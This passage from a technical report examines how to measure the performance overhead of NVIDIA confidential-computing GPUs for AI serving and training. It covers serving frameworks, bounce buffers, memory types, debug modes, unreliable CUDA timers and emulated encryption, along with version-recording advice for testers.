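A before-and-after measurement in the same paper is better evidence for the patch. On a single GPU with CC on, the worker thread cut TPOT from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the speed with CC off. The paper doesn't name the model or the load. Both values are close to those for Qwen3-8B at 64 requests, so the test probably used that model or a similar one. If it did, the patch removed the whole penalty in a case where the penalty was large.

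Yin and Wang had less success with a worker thread in vLLM. They tested their patch, which is about 30 lines long, on a B300 with Qwen3.6-27B. At 128 concurrent requests, it reduced the throughput loss from 22.0% to 15.3%. At 512, it reduced the loss from 16.5% to 8.3%, raising protected throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 unprotected.

In the second result, the patch closed about half the gap, recovering 492 of 994 tokens per second. Yin and Wang's paper describes this as closing up to 92% of the gap, but 92% is the patched server's throughput as a share of unprotected throughput. They warn that the result comes from a single campaign, which they couldn't repeat before losing access to the B300. The same idea raised protected throughput by 6 to 7% on an H200, which supports the mechanism, but the size of the gain on the B300 remains uncertain.

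The cause of vLLM's remaining slowdown after this repair is less clear. When Yin and Wang profiled the unpatched server, almost all the extra time (1.54 of 1.56 seconds) appeared in small copies in the other direction, from the CPU to the GPU. They tried several ways to combine these copies or reuse their memory, but none shortened TPOT by more than 1 millisecond, although CC mode had lengthened it by almost 9. Only changing the scheduling made a large difference. A profiler records where a thread spends its time, including time spent waiting for something elsewhere, so a slow operation in a profile isn't necessarily the one to fix.

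### Three serving engines on the same GPU

Verma and Drean compared the frameworks vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's own TensorRT-LLM, each serving Gemma 4 31B on a single B300. NVIDIA had adapted SGLang and TensorRT-LLM to CC mode, and both moved the readback to a worker thread. TensorRT-LLM also replaced some pinned memory with ordinary memory, which is faster under CC. The vLLM release had no such changes.

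In the inference tests, time per output token (TPOT) rose by as little as 1% with an adapted engine. With vLLM, it rose by about 30% under heavy load and by more than 100% when eight GPUs served only a few requests. The last figure comes from a much larger model, Kimi K2.6, so the fairest comparison between engines is the one under heavy load.

Each overhead percentage compares an engine's protected speed with its own unprotected speed, so a low percentage doesn't mean the engine is the fastest. An engine can have a small overhead because it is already slow without protection. A buyer choosing between engines also needs their protected speeds in tokens per second.

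The labels "adapted" and "unadapted" will also go out of date. Verma and Drean tested vLLM 0.22.0, a release candidate of TensorRT-LLM (1.3.0rc18), and a development build of SGLang. They have since made preliminary changes to vLLM that cut Gemma's overhead by 40% in some experiments, which would turn a 25% overhead into 15%. They also expect later NVIDIA drivers to take over some of this work, so a driver update alone could speed up an old framework under CC. In mid-2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the worker thread was not yet standard in released frameworks. A report that lists its framework as "SGLang", or even "SGLang 0.5.13", therefore leaves out whether the scheduler waits for every token.

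### Encryption instructions and the cryptographic library

The GPU encrypts and decrypts its side of each transfer in dedicated hardware, while the CPU in the VM does this in software, through OpenSSL. Asad and Grunseid checked this by tracing OpenSSL's decryption function while 8.25 GiB came back from a GPU. They counted 17,505 calls, which handled 8.44 GiB in total.

OpenSSL's speed at running the AES-GCM cipher depends on processor instructions. AES-GCM encrypts data and attaches a tag that reveals tampering. AES-NI instructions speed up the encryption, and PCLMUL speeds up calculating the tag. Newer processors also have wider versions, VAES and VPCLMUL, which work on several blocks of data at once.

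Yin and Wang measured the value of each set of instructions by switching it off inside the VM. Without AES-NI and PCLMUL, the combined bandwidth of transfers in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 gigabytes per second, a loss of 86%. Switching off only the wider versions of these instructions reduced it by 3.4%. Yin and Wang conclude that encryption speed doesn't limit bandwidth. They don't name the GPU they used.

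NVIDIA (2025) recommends OpenSSL 3.5.0 or newer in its operations guide, which seems to conflict with Yin and Wang's result. NVIDIA's reason is that these versions encrypt faster with AVX-512, a family of wide instructions, and it expects systems with bounce buffers to benefit most. The recommendation and the result can both be right, because they may apply to different workloads. Yin and Wang's 40.4 gigabytes per second is far more than one program normally gets through the bounce buffer, so their test probably ran many transfers in parallel and shared the encryption among several CPU cores. Asad and Grunseid found that a single stream uses only about one core per GPU. That core could encrypt 13.9 gigabytes per second, and the actual transfers ran at about 10. With so little spare encryption capacity, a slower OpenSSL could well reduce the speed of a single stream.

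None of the studies compared here ran the same AI workload on two versions of OpenSSL with everything else fixed. The version probably has little effect on decode, because each step moves so little data. Asad and Grunseid found that OpenSSL took up 0.5% of CPU time during decode with CUDA graphs. Model loading is more likely to be affected.

### Why GPU generations are not interchangeable

A Hopper result can't substitute for a Blackwell result, because only Blackwell encrypts the traffic between GPUs. NVIDIA announced that leaving out this encryption on Hopper improved performance. The two also assign GPUs differently. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes Hopper's multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, as giving one confidential VM all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches between them. On Blackwell, a VM can have fewer than eight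 GPUs.

Asad and Grunseid measured the penalty on four B200s. Copies between GPUs lost 11 to 12% of their bandwidth when dedicated copy hardware carried them out, and about 18% when the GPUs' main processors did. The delay for a small write rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. They report a 10% loss of bandwidth when summing partial results in tensor parallelism, but their figures of 185 gigabytes per second with CC off and 156 with CC on amount to a 16% loss.

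The loss of multicast is a less certain difference between Blackwell and Hopper, because NVIDIA's operations guide and the driver 580 release notes both say that Protected PCIe on Hopper doesn't support it either. Unless a later driver restored multicast on Hopper, its loss can't explain why Verma and Drean found higher multi-GPU overhead on Blackwell. Their other explanation has firmer support, since they measured a larger slowdown per kernel launch on Blackwell, even with one GPU.

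One comparison put the overhead of a fully loaded vLLM server at about 14% on Hopper and 25 to 30% on Blackwell, but the vLLM version changed along with the GPU. Gemma ran on vLLM 0.21.0 on the H200 and on 0.22.0 on the B300. Yin and Wang's comparison has a similar problem, since it used vLLM 0.22.1 on the H200 and a different build on the B300. Both comparisons found a larger relative loss on Blackwell, so a real difference between the generations is likely, but neither isolates its size.

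Naming the GPU generation isn't specific enough either. The RTX Pro 6000 is also a Blackwell GPU, but its memory chips sit outside the GPU package, unlike those of the B200 and B300, and CC mode encrypts the traffic to them, according to NVIDIA's release notes. It also has no NVLink, so it avoids the penalties on that connection. Yin and Wang measured a throughput loss of only about 10% on this GPU, so memory encryption can't have reduced throughput by more than that in their test, and it probably reduced it by much less.

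### Drivers and libraries that changed what testers could measure

The GPU's driver and part of its firmware change together. Gu and colleagues found that when an H100 starts, the driver sends it the firmware for the GPU System Processor, a small controller that manages the GPU and communicates with the driver. Updating the driver can therefore replace code on both sides of the protected connection. The VBIOS, a second piece of firmware, is stored on the GPU board and has its own version number.

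Early drivers ruled out many of the tests above. According to NVIDIA's notes, the first general release on Hopper limited a GPU to 18 CUDA contexts. A context is the state that the driver keeps for one program using the GPU. On the RTX Pro 6000, Yin and Wang raised transfer bandwidth from about 5 to 35 gigabytes per second by spreading the work over 24 contexts, which the first release would not have allowed. The 2025 operations guide no longer gives a fixed limit and states that it depends on the system.

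Support for multiple GPUs came even later. Protected PCIe required driver 570 and Hopper firmware 1.7.0 or newer, which is why Lee and colleagues had to emulate protection between GPUs in their training study. Driver 580, from August 2025, still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential VM. A user reports in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight B200s worked with encrypted NVLink under driver 590. Anyone who quotes a multi-GPU Blackwell figure from an earlier driver should explain how the tester obtained it.

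The clearest documented case of a version changing the overhead by itself is NCCL 2.26.2. NVIDIA warns in its driver 580 notes that applications can run up to 10% slower with this library version in Protected PCIe mode, and advises moving to 2.26.3. NVIDIA lists the slowdown as specific to that mode, so a tester who used 2.26.2 in both the protected and baseline runs would have counted it as overhead. The slowdown could be larger than the entire loss in many of NVIDIA's own B300 tests.

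An update can also raise the overhead without slowing the protected server. CUDA's programmatic dependent launch lets one kernel begin before the previous one has finished. The same release notes say that programs using it still work in CC mode but don't get the expected overlap, although the operations guide says it works normally inside CUDA graphs. If a new framework version starts using this feature outside a graph, the unprotected server speeds up but the protected one doesn't, so the overhead rises. A tester who updates the software must therefore measure both servers again, because an old unprotected baseline would hide the change.

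Testers sometimes can't go back to an earlier version. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, a Hopper server with firmware 1.8.0 or later can't return to 1.7.1 or earlier. CC mode also lacks the CUDA compatibility features that let programs built with a newer CUDA toolkit run on an older driver. A tester who wants a newer toolkit may therefore have to update the driver too, and then can't separate the effects of the two changes. Old firmware may also have security flaws, so an operator has good reason to prefer a measurement on current versions to an exact repeat of an old one.

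### The version record

NVIDIA's 2026 test of the B300 has one of the more complete published version records. The table lists that record's entries next to the details another tester would still need.

| Layer | NVIDIA's entry | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| CPU and its firmware | Intel TDX | Processor model, microcode revision, TDX module version |
| Virtual machine software | None | Versions of the hypervisor software and the VM's start-up firmware |
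| Host system | Ubuntu 25.10, kernel 6.17.0-20-generic | Kernel boot options |
| Guest system | Ubuntu 24.04.4, kernel 6.8.0-124-generic | Kernel boot options |
| GPU firmware | 1.4.x, VBIOS 97.10.64.00.0C | Full number of the firmware release |
| GPU driver and CUDA | 595.71.05 and 13.2 | Driver options |
| Cryptographic library | OpenSSL 3.6.0 | Encryption instructions available inside the VM |
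| Communication library | NCCL 2.28.9-1 | Settings that affect how GPUs exchange data |
| Serving framework | SGLang 0.5.12 image, with one patch to SGLang and one to FlashInfer | Exact image and patch revisions, and the launch command for each arm |

FlashInfer, in the last row, is a library of GPU functions that SGLang uses. NVIDIA identifies both patches by the numbers of their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. This is much better than writing "patched SGLang", but developers can revise a pull request after the test. A commit hash avoids this problem because it identifies one exact state of the code. Verma and Drean's version string for SGLang includes a commit hash.

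Container images also need a fixed, recorded version. Yin and Wang ran their B300 tests on the vLLM image tagged "latest", a label that the project moves to each new release, so someone who downloads "latest" today will get different software. Every image also has a digest, a fingerprint of its contents, which always refers to the same image.

Asad and Grunseid fill some of the gaps at the bottom of NVIDIA's table. They name the processor (an Intel Xeon 6767P), the TDX module (2.0.14), the hypervisor software (QEMU 11.0.0) and the VM's start-up firmware (OVMF 2025.02). They don't give the microcode revision or the versions of OpenSSL and NCCL. Their record and NVIDIA's together cover nearly every layer, but they describe different servers.

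Driver options belong in the record along with the version number, because they can change which hardware is in use while the version stays the same. In their single-GPU tests on the B300, Yin and Wang had to start the driver with NVLink disabled because a check of the connection otherwise stopped CUDA from loading. This probably did no harm with one GPU, but with several it would have forced all traffic between them onto a far slower path.

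The tester should read the versions from the running system in both arms, because a container can use its own copy of a library instead of the one installed in the VM. It is also useful to record the date of the test. Three of the four Blackwell studies used the same driver, which was released on 28 April 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)* (2026). By 3 August, NVIDIA had released a newer driver, listed in *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)* (2026), which none of the four studies had used.

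## Setting and checking the buffers between the confidential VM and the outside

A confidential VM's disk reads, network traffic and copies to the GPU all pass through bounce buffers. Two confidential VMs with identical software versions can therefore move data at different speeds if their buffers differ in size or in how programs use them.

A confidential VM needs buffers between itself and the outside because devices can't use direct memory access (DMA) on its private memory. Linux provides these buffers through SWIOTLB, a pool of shared memory that it sets aside at boot. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *DMA and swiotlb*, SWIOTLB lets existing device drivers work in a confidential VM without changes.

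When a program in the VM reads 128 KiB from a virtual disk, the Linux kernel reserves 64 slots of 2 KiB each in the pool and gives their address to the disk driver. It also copies the current contents of the private destination into those slots, even though the disk is about to overwrite them. The host then writes the disk data into the slots. Finally, the CPU copies the data into private memory and the kernel frees the slots. An ordinary VM needs only the host's write. Intel warns in *Trust Domain Extensions on 4th Gen Xeon Processors* that this copying can slow down programs that exchange a lot of data with devices, and plans to reduce the slowdown in later processors with a feature called TDX Connect.

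SWIOTLB copies data without encrypting it, and the host can read the whole pool, so software in the VM has to encrypt its own disk and network traffic. Data copied to the GPU is already encrypted when it enters its bounce buffer. NVIDIA's driver splits large copies to the GPU into pieces, which Asad and Grunseid found averaged about 517 KB on a B200.

### The size of SWIOTLB, and what happens when it fills up

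Linux normally reserves 64 MiB for the SWIOTLB pool. For confidential VMs, the code in *Memory Encryption Support Common Code* (Lendacky, 2016) sets the pool to 6% of the VM's memory, up to a maximum of 1 GiB. A VM reaches that maximum at about 17 GiB of memory, so nearly every GPU server gets a 1 GiB pool, however many disks and network cards it has.

The boot parameter `swiotlb=` changes the buffer size. For its TDX instances with NVIDIA GPUs, Alibaba Cloud's *Build a heterogeneous confidential computing environment* (2026) recommends `swiotlb=4194304,any`, which gives 8 GiB because the number is a count of 2 KiB slots. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot full SWIOTLB* labels the same value as a size in bytes, but entering a size in bytes would request 2,048 times too much memory.

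The kernel usually places the pool within the first 4 GiB of memory addresses, where 8 GiB can't fit, so the word `any` presumably lifts this restriction. Other kernels may not accept `any`, and a tester should check the pool's actual size after restarting. A larger pool also leaves less memory for everything else in the VM, including the cache of recently read files.

A DMA request can't wait for space, so if the pool has no room, the request fails and the kernel logs "swiotlb buffer is full". Lendacky warns of I/O errors and slowdowns in his code comments. On Alibaba's eight-GPU instances, attaching extra disks or network interfaces can exhaust the default pool and prevent the instance from starting. Some kernels can add memory to the pool while running, but typically only 4 MiB at a time, and according to the Linux kernel documentation, this is less useful for large confidential VMs.

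The error message can also be misleading. A log from January 2024 in the NVIDIA forum thread *Broken GPU state query failure in AMD + H100* shows a full-buffer error when only 693 of 524,288 slots were in use. The failed request was for 368,640 bytes, and SWIOTLB can't allocate more than 256 KiB (262,144 bytes) at once, so a larger pool would not have helped.

Performance can suffer well before the pool is full. The kernel divides the pool into areas, normally one per CPU, and each area has a lock that only one CPU can hold at a time. A CPU tries its own area first. If it finds too little space there, it searches the other areas and has to take each one's lock. The log contains no error in this case, but throughput stops rising as the load grows, and the CPUs spend more and more time waiting for locks in SWIOTLB code.

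Fast network cards are especially prone to this. Their queues for incoming data can hold on to much of the pool for long periods, even after an operator has made it as large as practical, according to the abstract of a talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026). The kernel then has to search more areas to find space for outgoing traffic. Older kernels had a worse problem, because the whole pool shared one lock. An early talk on TDX at the Linux Plumbers Conference called that lock a significant bottleneck.

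### Whether GPU copies use SWIOTLB

Verma and Drean give SWIOTLB as an example of the staging area for GPU copies and label it that way in their diagram. Asad and Grunseid checked this on a B200 with a tracepoint, a Linux kernel hook that records each use of SWIOTLB. It recorded virtual disk and network traffic but no GPU traffic.

The trace is better evidence than Verma and Drean's mention of SWIOTLB, which they make in passing and without a trace of their own. Both groups used the same GPU driver version. The 517 KB pieces also support the trace, since they are about twice the largest buffer SWIOTLB can allocate. Linux lets a driver avoid the pool by converting its own memory from private to shared, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*.

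Older drivers may have behaved differently. In the January 2024 log, the request for 368,640 bytes from SWIOTLB came from the NVIDIA GPU itself, so that driver used the kernel's pool for at least one kind of request. That request may not have been for an ordinary copy. The first requests came 11 seconds after boot, and NVIDIA's management tool found no working GPU afterwards, which suggests a failure while the driver was starting. Slides from the MLSys conference list six separate data paths between a confidential VM and its GPU, and a driver could use SWIOTLB for one of them and its own buffers for the rest.

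Alibaba's guide doesn't establish whether GPU copies use SWIOTLB with older drivers. It raises the pool to 8 GB before installing driver 550 or 570, even on machines with a single GPU, but the only reason it gives is the demand from disks and network interfaces. NVIDIA's 2025 operations guide doesn't mention SWIOTLB. GPU copies bypass SWIOTLB with driver 595, but with an older driver the tester has to run the trace to find out whether they do.

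### Tests that SWIOTLB settings can distort

If GPU copies bypass the pool, the pool's size should not affect a test that only copies data between CPU memory and the GPU, but it can affect any test that also uses a disk or a network.

Disk reads matter when a server loads a model or a training run reads its data. A disk that might use SWIOTLB accepts requests of at most 256 KiB, while one that doesn't may accept 512 KiB or more. The protected VM may therefore need twice as many requests to read the same file. If Linux still has the file cached in private memory, the VM doesn't read the disk, so a tester has to start both arms with the cache in the same state. Training data read from disk pass through two bounce buffers, first SWIOTLB and then the GPU driver's.

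The 60% network loss that Misono and colleagues measured in confidential VMs also came from bounce buffers. Their test program, iperf, sends data as fast as it can, and the large losses appeared when the CPUs were already busy. A chatbot sends and receives comparatively little text, so it should rarely come close to that loss, but a service that receives video might. If the program that generates the test requests runs inside the same VM as the model, its requests never reach the network card, and the result leaves out the network part of the overhead.

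A tester can measure the overhead of bouncing separately from that of memory encryption. In *swiotlb performance optimizations*, Gao (2022) booted an ordinary VM with `swiotlb=force`, which makes the VM use the pool even though its memory is not private. Comparing this VM with a normal one gives the overhead of the extra copying, and comparing it with a confidential VM gives the overhead added by the rest of the CPU's protection.

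### Pinned and ordinary memory

For copies to the GPU, the kind of CPU memory matters more than the size of any pool. Without protection, the GPU can read pinned memory directly, but the driver must first copy data from ordinary (pageable) memory into a pinned buffer.

*Towards GPU Passthrough in Intel TDX* (Sato, Uranami and colleagues, 2025) measured the normal difference between pinned and pageable memory on an RTX A2000, a workstation GPU without CC mode. Pinned memory averaged 25.8 gigabytes per second, both on bare metal and in an ordinary VM. Pageable memory reached 50 to 75% of that, or about 13 to 19 gigabytes per second. Virtualization made no difference to the pinned result, so it is unlikely to explain a large loss in a confidential VM.

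Verma and Drean found that CC mode reverses the order on the B300, making pinned memory slower than pageable memory. Their pageable result with CC off, 19.2 gigabytes per second, is close to the top of Sato and colleagues' range, although the B300 has a much faster connection. This would make sense if the CPU's extra copy sets the limit in both cases. CC mode adds encryption to the already slow pageable path, but it removes the direct access that gave pinned memory its whole advantage.

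This doesn't explain why pinned memory ends up slower than pageable memory. Verma and Drean guess that NVIDIA has not optimized that path for CC mode. NVIDIA's documents suggest a more specific cause: memory requested as pinned may not actually be pinned. Its early release notes for Hopper list pinned-memory functions as unsupported because the GPU can't read the VM's memory. According to the 2025 operations guide, in Hopper's multi-GPU mode the driver reports memory allocated as pinned as managed memory, which the driver moves between CPU and GPU as needed. If Blackwell does the same, this extra management could account for the slow copies, but neither document gives any speeds.

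A benchmark can also switch between the two kinds of memory without the tester noticing. The function `cudaHostRegister`, which pins memory that a program has already allocated, returns an error in CC mode. If the program then falls back to pageable memory, the test compares a baseline that uses pinned memory with a protected run that uses pageable memory.

### Streams and contexts

Programmers often speed up copying by using several CUDA streams, which are separate queues of commands for the GPU. With CC off, copies in different streams can overlap. Yin and Wang tested this on Blackwell with 32-byte copies from the GPU to the CPU. With CC off, the average time per copy fell from 17 microseconds with one stream to 13 with sixteen. With CC on, it barely changed, from 40 to 39. For large copies on an RTX Pro 6000 with CC on, bandwidth also barely changed, staying at 4.9 to 5.0 gigabytes per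 second regardless of the number of streams.

Extra CUDA contexts do help. In the earlier example, 24 contexts raised throughput from about 5 to 35 gigabytes per second. Separate processes, each with its own context, also reached 35. Yin and Wang conclude that all copies in one context share a small, fixed set of secure copy channels. NVIDIA's guide partly supports this conclusion, as it attributes the limit on the number of contexts to a system-wide limit on those channels.

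Asad and Grunseid tested a B200 with only one context. Copying to the GPU ran at 10.2 gigabytes per second with one or four CPU threads, 7.8 with eight, and 5.4 with sixteen. Because extra threads don't help, they advise spreading encrypted copying across several GPUs. Yin and Wang's results show that a single GPU can also copy faster if the program uses more contexts.

However, contexts are slow to set up. Yin and Wang measured 5.2 seconds to create eight contexts and 3.9 seconds to destroy them. A program that loads a large model may still gain from using contexts, especially if it reuses them, but setup could take up most of a short copy test.

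### Why one machine gives several bandwidths

Each of these choices changes the result of a copy test. The table shows published results for copying from the CPU to a B300, with the losses calculated from the bandwidths.

| Source | Test | CC off, GB/s | CC on, GB/s | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and Drean | Pinned memory | 55.7 | 4–11 | 80–93% |
| Verma and Drean | Pageable memory | 19.2 | 15.0 | 22% |
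| Yin and Wang | One context | 55.48 | 11.26 | 80% |
| Yin and Wang | Several processes, best result | 55.55 | 34.18 | 38% |

The size of each copy can matter even more. With CC on, Asad and Grunseid's B200 moved 0.13 gigabytes per second in copies of 4 KB and 9.64 in copies of 64 MB. At the lower speed, a 4 KB copy takes about 31 microseconds. A 64 KB copy takes only a few microseconds longer, so a fixed delay accounts for most of the time a small copy takes.

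Yin and Wang estimate a much longer delay of about 330 microseconds per copy. They inferred it from a profile of vLLM in which the program allocated new memory for many of its copies to the GPU. Their 32-byte copies from the GPU each took 40 microseconds in total, so not every copy has a 330-microsecond delay. Anyone estimating the overhead of small copies should time the same kind of copies that the workload makes.

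Some differences in measured bandwidth remain unexplained. Asad and Grunseid report about 10 GB/s to the GPU in their copy tests, but elsewhere in the same paper they give 3.5 GB/s with CC on and 51.6 GB/s with CC off. Yin and Wang's RTX Pro 6000 reached about 11.5 GB/s in one single-context test and 5 GB/s in another. The kind of memory or the copy size could explain the differences in both cases. Anyone publishing a bandwidth should therefore also report the direction, copy size, kind of memory, and number of threads, streams, contexts and processes.

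### Checking which buffer a workload uses

A tester can find out which buffers matter on a particular machine in six steps:

1. Record the `swiotlb=` setting, then read the pool's actual size and current use from the statistics in `/sys/kernel/debug/swiotlb`. The Linux kernel prints the number of areas in the boot log.
2. Turn on the kernel's `swiotlb_bounced` tracepoint and read a large file that is not in the cache. The disk should appear in the trace, which confirms that the trace works.
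3. Copy several gigabytes from CPU memory to the GPU and back. If the GPU appears in the trace, this driver uses SWIOTLB for at least some of its traffic.
4. If the GPU doesn't appear, trace OpenSSL's decryption function while copying data back from the GPU. The number of bytes decrypted should roughly match the number copied.
5. Run the real workload with the SWIOTLB trace on, and watch how much of the pool it uses. Search the kernel log for "swiotlb buffer is full", and compare the size of any failed request with the 256 KiB limit.
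6. If the workload uses much of the pool, double its size, restart the VM and repeat the timed test with tracing off. If the result changes, publish the figures for both sizes.

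## Avoiding debug modes, emulation and unreliable timers

Profiling tools can change the speed of the server they measure. On a protected GPU, some work only in a mode without the protection, and others stop working or return wrong numbers.

### NVIDIA's three modes

A GPU with CC support starts in one of three modes. The host chooses the mode by writing it to a small permanent memory on the GPU board and then resetting the GPU. The host can't change the mode while the GPU is running.

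| Mode | Security protections | Path between CPU and GPU | Performance counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Off | Off | Direct | On |
| CC-On | On | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Off |
| CC-DevTools | Off | Same as CC-On | On |

Performance counters are circuits that count events inside the GPU. Profilers use them to show developers where a program spends its time, but an attacker could use the same counts to infer what the program is doing. CC-On therefore turns them off, so developers need DevTools to find out why a program is slow in CC mode.

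NVIDIA's documents differ on what DevTools relaxes. NVIDIA's introduction to the H100 feature describes a partial mode with security protections disabled. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that all encryption paths and bounce buffers stay on and only access to the counters changes. In *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a talk by NVIDIA and Microsoft, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023) say that the protections are off but the driver uses the same paths as in CC-On, which fits both descriptions. The table follows their version.

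A DevTools run may therefore be nearly as slow as a CC-On run, which makes the mode useful for diagnosis but hard to recognize from speed alone. None of these documents compares the speed of the two modes. Inactive protections could make DevTools faster, and an attached profiler could make it slower, so a tester can't convert a DevTools timing into a production one. DevTools mode also doesn't protect customers, so an operator couldn't offer them a service in it.

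Testers can easily use DevTools by accident. A user in the NVIDIA forum thread *Is "CC mode = on" available?* noticed that the example command in NVIDIA's deployment guide set the mode to DevTools, so a tester who copied it would have measured the wrong mode. In CC-On, the driver won't run programs until the user or NVIDIA's attestation software sets a "ready" bit, normally after checking the GPU. According to NVIDIA's driver 580 notes, that bit is already set in DevTools, so the GPU would have run the tester's programs without an error.

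Attestation detects this mistake because the GPU's signed report records its mode, and a GPU in DevTools mode fails the check. The mode can't change without a reset, so one report per GPU start is enough to show which mode a set of timings came from.

### Debug settings and Secure Boot in the VM

The confidential VM has a debug setting of its own, which the host fixes when it creates the VM. In TDX, a debug bit in the VM's attributes lets the host read and change the VM's private memory and processor state. In SEV-SNP, a debug bit in the guest policy lets the host have AMD's security processor decrypt the VM's memory. Each bit appears in the platform's signed report, so a remote customer can check it without trusting the host.

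The processor encrypts a VM's memory even when debugging is allowed, so the debug bit alone should have little effect on speed. However, a debugger that pauses the VM or reads its memory could slow it considerably. A tester should still reject any run with the bit set, because the host could read everything in the VM.

Secure Boot is a separate feature that checks software signatures when a machine starts. The firmware checks the first program it loads, that program checks the kernel, and the kernel checks its drivers. A confidential VM repeats these checks inside itself. Wang and colleagues report that Secure Boot was off in their H100 tests. They treat this as limiting their conclusions about security, but express no similar reservation about their performance figures.

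That seems right, because the checks run while software loads, before the server answers its first request, so they can't explain throughput gaps of around 20% in steady serving. Wang and colleagues also list the setting once for the whole platform, which suggests it was the same in both arms.

Turning off Secure Boot could affect speed indirectly. Secure Boot commonly stops Linux from loading unsigned drivers, so without it a tester can use a modified driver, which may be faster or slower than the official one. Wang and colleagues started from a ready-made system image with NVIDIA's driver 580, and their description gives no sign that they modified it. Turning off Secure Boot does weaken the security claim, because the VM could have started with an altered kernel or driver. Attestation might still reveal the change, but only to a customer who compares the measurements of the loaded software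 with known good values. The VM's setting doesn't affect the GPU's own secure boot, which accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

### Timers that run backwards

Programmers usually time GPU work with CUDA events. The program places one marker before the work and another after it, the GPU records the time as it reaches each marker, and `cudaEventElapsedTime` returns the difference. Asad and Grunseid found that this difference can be negative in CC mode.

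They describe the fault as deliberate, since precise timers could help an attacker infer what a GPU is computing. NVIDIA's driver 580 notes describe it as a gap that a future release might fill, and its later operations guide calls the function inaccurate and advises against using it. Whatever the reason for the fault, the advice to testers is to avoid the function. It can return negative times, which are easy to notice, but its positive times may be just as wrong. PyTorch's event timer relies on the same function, so a benchmark can depend on it without calling it directly.

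Bad timings can also slow the server itself. Serving frameworks often include an autotuner, which times several versions of a GPU function at start-up and keeps the fastest. If the event timers are unreliable, it may keep a slow version, and the protected server then runs slowly for as long as it is up. This slowdown is real, but it comes from a poor choice of function, not from encryption. Asad and Grunseid changed the autotuner to use the GPU's global timer, which code running on the GPU can read directly.

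A tester can use the same clock for short operations, after checking its resolution. For longer ones, the CPU's ordinary clock is enough, provided that the program waits for the GPU to finish before reading the clock. Timing short operations one by one with the CPU's clock introduces an error. Verma and Drean found that launching a function on a B300 and waiting for the result took 14 microseconds with CC off and 55 with CC on. If timed singly, a function that needs 100 microseconds of GPU time in both modes would appear to take about 114 microseconds with CC off and 155 with CC on, an overhead of 36%. If the program instead launched a thousand copies in a row and waited once at the end, each launch would overlap with the previous copy's work, and the average would be close to 100 microseconds in both modes.

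End-to-end serving tests mostly avoid the problem, because the program that sends the requests can time the answers with its own clock.

### Profilers that see nothing, and tracing that slows the server

The sources also disagree about Nsight Systems, NVIDIA's main profiling tool. According to the operations guide, firewalls block it in CC mode. Asad and Grunseid ran it, but its GPU tracing turned off automatically. Nsight Systems can therefore finish normally and produce a profile with no GPU activity, which a reader could mistake for an idle GPU.

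Profiling from the CPU's side still works. Asad and Grunseid traced system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) and could see the CPU sending commands to the GPU's controller. They also recommend sampling which functions the CPU is running, and marking named stages in the program so that their start and end times are recorded. These methods show when the CPU was waiting, but not what the GPU was doing during that time.

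To time each command sent to the GPU, Asad and Grunseid had to use what they call GPU debug mode, which is presumably DevTools, although they don't use that name. This mode added overhead, so they used the traced runs only to find out where the time went and took their throughput and latency figures from separate runs without tracing. Other testers should do the same. If a trace attributes half of the added time to launches, that share is useful evidence, but the trace's total time doesn't measure how a production server performs.

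### A GPU left in a stale state

Asad and Grunseid measured 16% overhead in an early run of a workload that showed 2% after a clean boot. They traced the error to earlier programs that had used several CUDA contexts at once and left the protected GPU in an abnormal state.

Throughput alone does not distinguish this fault from a slowdown caused by waiting for the CPU, but the GPU's power draw helps to do so. A protected GPU that is waiting for the CPU has lower utilization and draws less power than an unprotected one, as in the Qwen3-8B test above. The stale GPU reported 100% utilization and drew more power while completing less work.

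Asad and Grunseid's remedy is to reboot between runs. Restarting only the test program may not be enough, since the driver and the GPU keep their state. Reloading the driver alone doesn't work in CC mode, because the driver destroys the encryption keys it shares with the GPU when it shuts down, and the GPU can't establish new ones until a reset has wiped its memory. NVIDIA therefore tells operators to turn on persistence mode, which keeps the driver loaded while no program is using the GPU. A tester should turn it on in both arms, because otherwise the unprotected driver may have to set up the GPU again each time a test program starts.

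Rebooting also empties the operating system's file cache, so both arms need the same reboot and then the same warm-up before each run. Tests that use many contexts to speed up copying should run last or be followed by a reboot.

| Fault in CC mode | What the tester sees | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA event timers are unreliable | Negative or wrong times, or a badly tuned server | The GPU's global timer, or the CPU's clock over many repetitions |
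| GPU profiling switches itself off | A profile without GPU activity | CPU-side profiling and system-call tracing |
| Tracing each command needs debug mode | Extra overhead in the traced run | Separate runs without tracing for all published speeds |
| Earlier programs leave the GPU in a stale state | Full utilization and high power with low throughput | A reboot before each run, in both arms |

### Emulated protection: the 41.6-fold slowdown

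The largest published slowdown comes from the training study in which Lee and colleagues emulated the protection between GPUs. Verma and Drean describe it as a study of several Hopper GPUs with emulated drivers. That is broadly right, but Lee and colleagues emulated the encryption the driver would have arranged, rather than the driver itself, and their evaluation section doesn't name the GPUs used in the multi-GPU runs.

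The encryption code used OpenSSL on the CPU and custom CUDA functions for AES-GCM on the GPU, where they ran on the same processors as the training arithmetic. Each step in calculating AES-GCM's tamper-detecting tag normally depends on the one before, so the code split the data into as many as 65,536 pieces and calculated the tags in parallel.

They checked this code against real CC mode on a single H100, with driver 550.54.13 and an Intel Xeon Gold 6548Y+. For ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, two image-recognition models, the emulated training times were within 16% and 13% of the real ones. For the language models, the emulated and real times differed by an average of 1.3%. Lee and colleagues attributed the larger errors to their CPU code, which encrypted 1.82 gigabytes per second, while NVIDIA reported 4 gigabytes per second for its own code.

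But the check used a single GPU, so it covers only traffic between the CPU and the GPU. Training on short texts produces very little of that traffic, so a close match for the language models was almost guaranteed. The check provides little evidence about the speed of encryption between GPUs, which is the source of the study's largest slowdowns.

To see why, it helps to follow one exchange. The GPUs add together their corrections to the weights, called gradients, by passing them around a ring:

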